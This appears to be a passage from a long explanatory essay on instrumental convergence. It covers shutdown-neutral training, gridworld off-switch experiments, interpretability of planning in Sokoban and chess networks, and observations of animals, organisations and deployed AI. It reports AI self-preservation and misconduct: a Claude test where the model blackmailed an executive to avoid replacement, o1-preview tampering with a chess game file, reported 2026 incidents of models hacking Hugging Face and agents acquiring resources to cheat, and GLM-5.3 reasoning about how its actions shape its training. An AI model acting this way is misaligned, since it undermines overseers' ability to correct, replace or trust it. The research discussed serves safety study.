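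The researchers wanted an agent that delays its shutdown half the time, rather than one that never presses the button, because an agent that prefers short runs might give something up to hasten its shutdown, for instance by misbehaving until someone switches it off. A neutral agent shouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world, where resisting usually means giving something up. Thornley and colleagues compare a neutral agent that did resist to a person who decides to settle a choice by flipping a coin, and then pays to have the coin weighted.

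In the depot, the robot's planner locked the cover because that allowed it to deliver five boxes instead of three. A neutral robot could have the same goal and the same model, but it would compare the options separately for each time at which it might stop. If it stops at noon, it will have delivered three boxes if it left the cover open and only two if it locked it. If it runs until five o'clock, it can deliver all five boxes either way. As long as each option leaves some chance of both stopping times, locking is never better and sometimes worse, so the neutral robot leaves the cover open.

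### How much of this carries over

Agents that choose randomly in a grid are predicted to also refuse to sacrifice performance to run for longer, but so far the tests of this prediction use language models. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online account that the researchers updated in October 2026, corrects their earlier figures, which had partly reflected the order in which the options appeared. They retrained four models on simple choices about when to shut down, then offered them a new kind of choice. In one example, a model has a 35% chance of running for longer and can raise this to 75% by doing slightly worse work regardless of when it stops. This would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline.

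Models trained only for high scores accepted such offers 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 93% after neutral training. The drop was 5 to 20 percentage points, and 17 to 27 where there was less to gain. It doesn't seem to be noise, because the models still made the sensible choice at least 94% of the time when influencing shutdown improved their work without any sacrifice. So the training generalises in the predicted direction. But in most answers the models still gave something up to influence shutdown, which is far from the neutrality that the theory requires.

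Thorstad also argues that neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent collects, even when it works. The usefulness score compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. In one of the grids that Cullen and colleagues describe, the best short run collects 2 and the best long run collects 4. An agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. If the long run offered 100, the neutral agent would average 51. The loss has no upper limit, and Thorstad thinks that agents should often prefer a longer run because they can do more good in it.

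Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful", but say that agents trained to maximise total coins would be liable to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they behave like agents that are certain they can't affect when they will be shut down. How much usefulness is lost by making an agent neutral probably depends on the job. The loss is small if other people decide how long the system runs. But if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot might refuse to spend ten minutes charging.

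Neutrality also covers only the timing of shutdown. When asked online whether neutral agents might create other agents to carry on their work, the researchers replied that the basic idea doesn't rule this out if it looks worthwhile no matter how long the original agent runs. They expect such attempts to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them.

Even so, the grid results are evidence against one reading of instrumental convergence, that pursuing a goal well is enough to make an agent choose to run longer. The neutral agents pursue coins competently, and running longer would get them more, but they don't consistently choose to do so. To make that choice consistently, an agent also has to compare outcomes across different lifespans, which ordinary training on total reward teaches it to do.

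### Tempting means that a designer supplied

In nearly all of these environments, the designers placed the convergent means where the agent would find it. The button in the off-switch grid is a short detour from the agent's path, and stepping on it disables the interruption, so an agent that moves at random will soon do so by accident. These experiments can therefore estimate how likely a learner is to adopt a convergent means after finding one, but not how often it would find one in an environment that wasn't arranged for the purpose.

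The layout also largely determines which behaviour is best. Thornley and colleagues tested a grid with one coin for each episode length and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100. With no discounting, an agent that cares only about coins should delay shutdown when the longer episode has the more valuable coin and let the episode end early when the shorter one does. An experimenter could make shutdown avoidance look universal or rare by moving the coins. The thesis is about most goals, so to test it directly, researchers would have to sample many reward functions in an environment they hadn't designed around an off-switch, then count how many of the trained agents protect themselves.

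Safe behavior in a gridworld is weaker evidence than unsafe behavior. Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a harder one. They also warn that the tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. Rainbow ignored a button in a warehouse of a few dozen squares, which is little evidence of how a system that could learn what buttons are for would behave.

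The small learners probably have no concept of an off-switch. A2C treats the button as a square that tends to come before higher rewards. Their behaviour shows that a system can avoid shutdown without understanding it, but not what a system that did understand it would do. A more capable system might recognise, as Thorstad says, that surplus keys are pointless, but it might also notice ways of staying on that its designers had overlooked. Of the agents described here, only the box-riding seekers found a means that nobody had planned to give them, and it took them hundreds of millions of games.

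## Goals and plans inside trained networks

A trained network that presses a button to avoid interruption may only have a habit of stepping on the button's square. The delivery planner, by contrast, locked its cover because a search through its model led to that step. Habit and planning can look the same from outside, so researchers must change the circumstances or examine the network's workings to tell them apart. They have found that training can produce something like a planner in a system that wasn't built with one. It is less clear whether training has also produced anything like a list of goals.

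### A test for habits

Psychologists who study animals use a test called *reward devaluation* to distinguish goals from habits. A rat learns to run to a spot in a maze for water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, it was probably seeking the water, but if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that the rat should need very little new training to change course. This matters because a habit will also fade after enough trips without a reward.

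The Keys and Chests agents fail this test because they kept collecting keys that had become useless. But failing shows only that the behaviour doesn't depend on the reward in question, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would also fail.

According to Abel and Ho, a goal representation has to steer behaviour towards actions likely to achieve the goal, overriding habits if necessary. It also has to combine with other goals and new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will start stretching after learning that it prevents injuries.

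Instrumental convergence depends heavily on a system combining its goals with its knowledge. The delivery planner started locking the cover when the engineer added the caretaker's visit to its model, although its goal stayed the same. Good habits can't replace this combination. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat has two good routes, one to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other to the same big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

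### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable, and good play requires thinking ahead. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a kind of network that plays Sokoban well. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates this memory three times before every move.

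In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in this memory. They guessed that a plan might record, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, with "never" for a move that won't happen again. To check, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers and output a label. Probes given the 32 numbers for a square predicted these moves far better than probes given the board itself, so the probes were unlikely to be computing the moves themselves.

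The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. The routes develop over the first few updates. Some grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several grow at once. In one level, the network started with a direct route, which was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed a box's target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately. The agent also solved more levels with this extra time, and it began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the arrows emerged.

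The arrows could still be a by-product of whatever process chose the moves, so Bush and colleagues altered them to see if the agent's behavior changed. They used 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random patterns of similar strength.

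| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The network also formed plans in levels unlike any in its training, including some where walls appeared and disappeared. That resembles the delivery planner's response to the caretaker.

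### How the plans grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because many of the numbers stored for each square stand for a single direction. A high value in a "push right" slot, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. They call each such slot, taken across the whole board, a *path channel*. Erasing what 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

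The weights that connect neighbouring squares extend the routes. If "push right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right, where the box would end up, so in effect they contain part of the rules of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can grow. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to extend the network's abilities. When they multiplied the connecting weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

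The researchers conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They also found a harmless difference between what the network learned to value and its reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points in training, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to take the shorter of two routes because that one connects box and target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

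The network saves steps, but its path channels show no sign that extra steps are undesirable. Someone who looked only in those channels might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't try to save steps. This matters when looking for convergent goals inside networks, because efficiency is on Omohundro's list. However, training rewarded saving steps directly, so the behavior need not have arisen as a means to another goal.

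It is fair to call this planning, but the goal is harder to separate from the rest of the system than it was in the delivery planner. The network's weights start routes at target squares, so nobody has to supply the goal of putting boxes on targets. The network can combine this goal with new facts about walls, but these experiments didn't give it a second goal.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

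Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which still plays strongly when it chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network has no built-in search, but it is a less clear-cut case than the Sokoban network because it learned by imitating the results of the engine's searches.

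In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this by *activation patching*, which meant running the network on a slightly altered position, copying its internal numbers for one square, and pasting them into a run on the original position. Across 22,500 difficult puzzles, pasting numbers into the square of the third move, counting both players' moves (h4 in this example), had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, no other square had nearly as much effect.

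They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The puzzles were chosen because Leela solves them and a weaker network doesn't, so these figures don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

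*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, and the seventh is apparently near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. For example, the component that matters most when the opponent captures the piece just moved matters less in other positions.

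Later work on the same network shows why it is risky to infer behaviour from mechanism. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the winning move appeared at a middle layer but the final output was a different move. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, and in 97% of cases the part of the network that predicts the game's result rated the correct move above the one the network played. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

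Sandmann and colleagues traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they shifted the network's internal numbers away from caution about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective didn't cause the failures, since the search that generates training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move in these positions. The network had probably learned that caution usually works and played cautiously even where it didn't.

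This is a real counterpart to the delivery robot that runs an old routine while its planner prints a good plan. Finding a plan inside a network doesn't establish that the plan determines what the network does. In these puzzles, the network cautiously protects its king and pieces, which help with winning, even when doing so means missing a win. As with the surplus keys, this looks more like a learned preference for a useful means than a calculation that the means is useful.

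### What a competent agent must know

Researchers have examined few networks in this much detail. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

The environment is a finite Markov decision process with no specified reward function, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state. It takes a goal and the history so far as input and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report it". The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

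The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot can succeed either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than 60 times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a competent robot presses blue. We then raise the threshold until the robot switches to red, which it will do near 70. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes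 the estimate less accurate.

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one with a failure rate of one half. At depth 10,001, the error is below 0.01 even for the second agent. So an agent that handles very long tasks must have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must reach on the very next step, its choices give no useful information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals made up of two different subgoals.

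The theorem shows that an outsider could recover the information from the agent's choices, but not that the agent has a separate model or uses one. The Sokoban studies are better evidence on that point, though they cover only one kind of network in detail.

An agent can't reason about being switched off unless its world model includes that possibility, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The model may also miss rare events. Even a perfect agent at depth 101 could misjudge the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event by more than four times its value, so it might treat the event as impossible. Similarly, Abel and Ho note that a person driving across town can leave the bike paths out of their mental map without choosing a worse route.

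Even a complete world model doesn't make a system protect itself, because the informal argument requires other features too. The agents in the theorem are unusual because they pursue any goal they are given, and this competence can itself imply convergent behaviour. In the depot, locking the cover made five deliveries certain, while asking the caretaker gave at most an 80% chance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 for that goal must therefore lock the cover, while one with a failure rate of 0.3 could ask instead. This follows from the definition of competence, without assuming a world model.

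We also can't use the theorem to find an unfamiliar agent's goals, because its method starts with known goals and works out the model. Finding an unknown goal requires another approach, such as inferring it from the agent's behaviour and a known model.

### Classifying networks by their training

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They compare three possible origins for a policy: it could be random, nearly optimal for a random reward function, or nearly optimal for a *sparse* one, which gives reward in only a few places. An agent with sparse rewards has to look further ahead, so they treat sparse training as a sign of stronger goal-directedness. The score is the ratio of the policy's probabilities under two origins, such as sparse and ordinary rewards. Since the two origins start out equally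 likely, a classifier can estimate the ratio. If it gives an 80% probability that a policy came from sparse rewards, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

They first trained classifiers on small decision processes with ten states and four actions, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did so less often and reached more states, roughly as Turner and colleagues' theorems about power would suggest. But this classifier uses what a policy does, so it is another measure of behaviour.

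The second test did look inside networks. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. To imitate sparse reward, they had some copies learn from only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, and others from every token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it runs. The classifier also worked on copies trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two groups.

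It seems doubtful that this classifier detects goals. A model that learned from one random token per answer has had less feedback, but there is no obvious reason it would plan further ahead or pursue an outcome more strongly. The classifier may simply recognise traces of the training procedure. To show that it detects goals, it would have to predict something independent, such as whether a model finds a new route when the old one is blocked. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

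Rajcic and Søgaard, who are sceptical that goals can be measured objectively, also argue that the same goal can take very different forms in different networks, and that part of a goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe couldn't predict from a network's weights which task it had learned.

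That experiment shows less than they suggest. Its networks sorted points into classes and had no environment to act in, and its probe read raw weights, while Xu and Rivera's classifier read activations. The Sokoban work is also a partial counterexample, since Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of plan and the same mechanism for extending it in four more networks they had trained separately. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game, so the objection still applies to a single classifier meant to recognise goals in any network.

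### A language model in a grid

Researchers can also look for a map and a plan inside language models, which take their goals from written instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model reasons in writing before each move, so they trained probes on its activations before and after this reasoning.

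Before reasoning, the best probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39%. The map is therefore harder to read than the Sokoban network's plan. The best probe nearly always marked the goal, but often marked neighbouring squares too. After reasoning, the map became less accurate, but accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The best accuracy for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

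Arghal and colleagues also used the map to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of its surroundings. This is a sensible way to separate a lack of ability from a lack of a goal, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even a wrong map would make many moves look right. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded one. The researchers found that the fit improved when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

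One part of the study amounts to a devaluation test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. So the model mostly treated the key as a means to the goal, but kept some tendency to go for it when it was useless. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. A Sokoban network trained from scratch couldn't have learned such an association.

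The causal evidence is much weaker than it is for Sokoban. Replacing activations changed the model's choice of moves only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. The probes show that the model contains information about the map and the plan, but it is less certain that the model uses this information in the form the probes detect.

### No represented goal of staying on

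None of these studies reports a network with an internal goal of staying in operation or gaining resources, and none was designed to look for one. Such a goal would have been of little use in the environments tested. Sokoban has no off-switch, chess moves cannot affect the computer, and the language model's grids contained nothing worth accumulating. The nearest candidates are the chess network's caution and the language model's attraction to keys, but neither concerns the system's own operation.

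Existing methods could test whether a trained agent protects itself as a means to its goal. Researchers could train a network like the Sokoban player on many levels where an interruption sometimes ends the episode and the agent can prevent it. They could then probe whether the network represents the coming interruption, and alter that representation to see if the agent stops protecting itself. If they next made the interruption harmless, an agent that protected itself only as a means should quickly stop, while one that valued staying on or had formed a habit would continue. Varying the reward across networks would also help.

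A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a probe finds only what its designer thinks to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the published findings. On average, their main system recovered 8.33 of the original study's 11 findings, though it missed that plans grow from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for. In Sokoban, there is an obvious thing to look for, since a plan has to include where the boxes will go. It is much less obvious how a network would represent a goal of staying on.

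## Observations of living things, organisations and deployed AI

Unlike a Sokoban network, which has nothing to protect outside the game, animals, companies, governments and commercial AI agents face real threats and can gather real resources. If instrumental convergence holds for anything with goals, it should show in their behaviour. Most of them protect themselves and accumulate resources. But in each group, something other than reasoning from ends to means could produce the same behaviour, and nobody can rerun history with one cause removed to check.

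### Animals and people

Nearly every animal avoids danger and looks for food, and many store food or defend a territory. Natural selection would produce these behaviours whether or not the thesis is true. An animal that takes no care to stay alive usually leaves fewer offspring, so its carelessness tends to die out. Animals don't have to understand that survival serves their other aims. Even bacteria swim away from some poisons, presumably without reasoning that they must survive to divide.

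When survival and reproduction conflict, animals often behave in ways that favour reproduction. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry mentions the honeybee, whose sting kills it, and the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating. A worker bee rarely breeds, but its sting protects a colony of relatives that carry many of the same genes. Rescuing the thesis by saying that the bee's final goal is to defend the hive would mean choosing the goal to fit the behaviour, which is the triviality problem again.

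People are better evidence because they can reason about means, and money is probably the best case. Banknotes are too recent for evolution to have given us a drive to collect them, yet people who want a house, a revolution or time to write poetry all try to get money. Money also passes the devaluation test. In November 2016 the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up most of the country's cash by value, were no longer legal tender. People who had been saving these notes queued at banks to get rid of them. They had wanted the notes for what the notes could buy, so this is a mild form of instrumental convergence. Evolution still plays a part, since the things people buy include food and status.

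Some critics of the thesis think the role of selection in living things is a reason to expect AI to be different. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argue that AI never needed to evolve, so it lacks a survival instinct and the urge to dominate that comes with it. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly contrasts organisms, which harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, with current AI systems, which pursue only goals that someone else assigns. Hossaini worries that digital systems might acquire the kind of agency organisms have, which wouldn't require great intelligence.

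This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to inherit an animal's fear of death, but it doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who derive self-preservation from whatever goal a system has. Boudry accepts that their argument doesn't rely on selection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same reply to LeCun in a public exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy Markov decision process in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The optimal policy is to press the button, although the model includes no instincts.

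LeCun answered that this would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. This is a different disagreement, about whether competent designers would remove the incentive that Russell claims exists. The learners trained from scratch, which also have no evolutionary past, suggest that the incentive can at least affect what a simple system learns.

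Boudry suggests how to remove it. Designers should make every goal conditional and temporary, so that a system pursues the goal only while it is running and subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. An engineer could write both rules into the depot planner's goal file, and the planner would presumably leave the switch alone. Their effect on a trained network is less clear, because a reward function can penalise only the resistance it detects during training, and the network may still learn a different goal.

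Selection could also come to affect AI. Boudry agrees that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision for many generations would probably end up resisting attempts to switch them off, and thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, believes that competition between developers already amounts to natural selection among AI systems, while Boudry compares it to domestication, in which people breed for friendliness and obedience. If Boudry is right, selection also confounds evidence against instrumental convergence. An AI product that never resists shutdown might be the result of customers and developers discarding uncooperative ones for years.

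### Organisations that outlive their purpose

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The foundation paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects rather than close, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its local volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), had expected it to find a new purpose.

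Cases like this fit the thesis rather badly, although people often cite them as self-preservation by an organisation. If the final goal was to defeat polio, the foundation had an instrumental reason to survive only until polio was beaten. After that, its survival no longer served the goal, just as surplus keys were of no use to the agents in Keys and Chests. Perhaps the real goal was always broader, such as children's health, in which case a national network of experienced fundraisers was well worth keeping. Or perhaps survival had become a goal in itself.

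Another, simpler explanation is that the foundation's staff wanted to keep their jobs, and its volunteers may have enjoyed the work and each other's company. These personal goals could keep an organisation going even if the organisation itself had no goals.

Selection also affects which organisations can be observed, since charities that close when they finish the job are no longer there to be counted. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), by the economist Armen Alchian, makes the general point about firms with an analogy. If thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations, all the cars still moving will soon be on that road, even though none of the drivers knew about the petrol. Similarly, the firms that happen to make money survive in a market. An economy full of firms with cash reserves is therefore weak evidence that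 anyone reasoned from a goal to the need for cash.

Firms provide evidence that animals can't, because they often write their plans down. A business plan for borrowing money to build a factory explicitly includes both the means and the end, much as the delivery planner's output does. This is good evidence of instrumental reasoning by the people who wrote the plan, rather than by the firm itself.

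### States that seek security

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz came very close to stating the thesis for states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he allows that states may want almost anything, from conquering the world to being left alone, but argues that survival is a precondition for any aim except a state's own disappearance. No world government protects states from one another, so each must look after its own security. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), goes further and argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because the strongest state is the safest.

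This school of thought, known as realism, fits a good deal of history. Monarchies, democracies and communist governments have all raised armies and looked for allies. But Waltz assumes the survival motive, so his theory can't be evidence for it. His explanation also includes competition. States that neglected their defences were more likely to disappear, so the ones we observe would look concerned with security even if most states had never given it much thought. Governments also consist of people who want to stay alive and, usually, to stay in office.

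Not all states keep an army or try to survive. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived, which is easier in a period when few states disappear through conquest. In 1990, East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany, and the state ceased to exist. Many East Germans expected to live better under the other government, so keeping their own state would not have served their aims. In both cases, though, citizens and their representatives did the reasoning, not the state itself. Likewise, staying on would not have served the delivery robot's goal when a faster replacement was ready to take over once it switched off. Such exceptions are expected if systems pursue survival as a means to other ends, but not if they have an indiscriminate drive to survive.

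### Chess engines stay out of it

Unlike organisations and living things, chess engines have no human members or history of natural selection that could explain their behaviour. They pursue a single goal better than any person can, but do nothing to keep themselves running. Boudry points out that an engine about to deliver checkmate will not resist a reboot. In Boudry's view, this is because an engine's goal is confined to one game, or even one move, whereas a person's goals persist across situations.

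A short-lived goal can't be the whole explanation, because a reboot in the middle of a game would prevent the engine from winning that game. The engine's narrow model and limited actions matter more. Even an engine whose goal covered its results over the next thousand games would find no move on the board that would keep it from being unplugged.

In a timed game, a chess engine that runs out of time loses, so thinking time is a resource it needs for every win. But the positions that an engine like Stockfish searches don't include the clock. Its programmers wrote a separate routine to decide how long it should think about each move. The engine shows efficiency, one of Omohundro's drives, because its programmers saw that time was useful and wrote a rule for using it.

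Giving a chess player a wider range of actions can change its behaviour a lot. For *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language-model agents to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to tamper with the game, for instance by overwriting the file that stored the position. This is cheating, not self-preservation, but it supports the explanation because the goal was still to win at chess and the agents could take actions that no chess engine's search includes.

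### Imitation and role-play

Unlike chess engines, language-model agents can reason about off-switches, money and themselves, and their actions can affect real computers. They have also learned from a great deal of text in which people and fictional robots fight for survival.

In a test, Anthropic's model Claude handled email for a fictional company whose chief technology officer planned to replace Claude that afternoon. Claude found evidence in the inbox that the officer was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it unless the replacement was cancelled. Boudry attributes the threat to Claude's skill at continuing a story. On this view, blackmail was the obvious next event because the emails included a deadline and a secret, and colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were being executed.

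Imitation is a plausible explanation, though the test can't establish it. If Claude was continuing a story, the dramatic details should matter more than whether staying in operation would help with its assigned work. If it was protecting its ability to do the work, a dull description of the same threat should have much the same effect, and the blackmail should stop once another system is certain to do the work equally well. Boudry, who would not give current agents free access to anyone's email or bank account, adds that imitation can itself be dangerous.

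Some of the best-known anecdotes have also lost important details in retelling. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a worker online and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls this account "wildly misleading" because it leaves out the researchers' part in the experiment.

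The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to attribute to a scripted scene. In July, news outlets reported that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reports about models from Anthropic and Meta followed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, describes groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated "to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access". This looks a lot like what the thesis predicts, since access and resources are useful for cheating on almost any task.

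Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to describing these events as if the models had intentions. The people Salvaggio criticises include Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who believes that the models attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. The warning is reasonable, but researchers can test for instrumental convergence without settling what an intention is, by asking whether the agents would have left the network alone if breaking in had not helped with their tasks.

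### Seeking power out of habit

Training could also make a model seek power even if it has no story to copy and does not calculate that power would help. Turner's essay *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) describes one way this could happen. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without help, and training will strengthen whatever behaviour achieves this. If gaining access, money or influence often helps, the system may come to seek them for their own sake.

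Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, combines this route with imitation. A language model can produce many characters, or personas, and training partly selects which one it will usually present. That persona may come with a desire for power, which reinforcement learning may strengthen. Taylor worries mainly that such a model could be very good at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a hack would help a larger plan. It might then carry out dangerous actions as part of a bid for power that has no chance of success.

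Taylor thinks this danger will arrive earlier than the one in the usual arguments, which assume that a system seeks power only when it has some chance of winning. That seems right if the tendencies exist. It also means an incident can be alarming without being evidence for instrumental convergence. A rational power-seeker would not attempt a hopeless plan, so hopeless attempts would suggest habit or imitation.

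### A model that reasons about its own training

The best recent observation related to goal preservation concerns GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might change later versions through training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

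They call this *update-aware reasoning*. In these transcripts, GLM-5.3, unlike the delivery planner, represents that its dispositions could change and prefers some changes to others. The goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training only in order to keep those goals.

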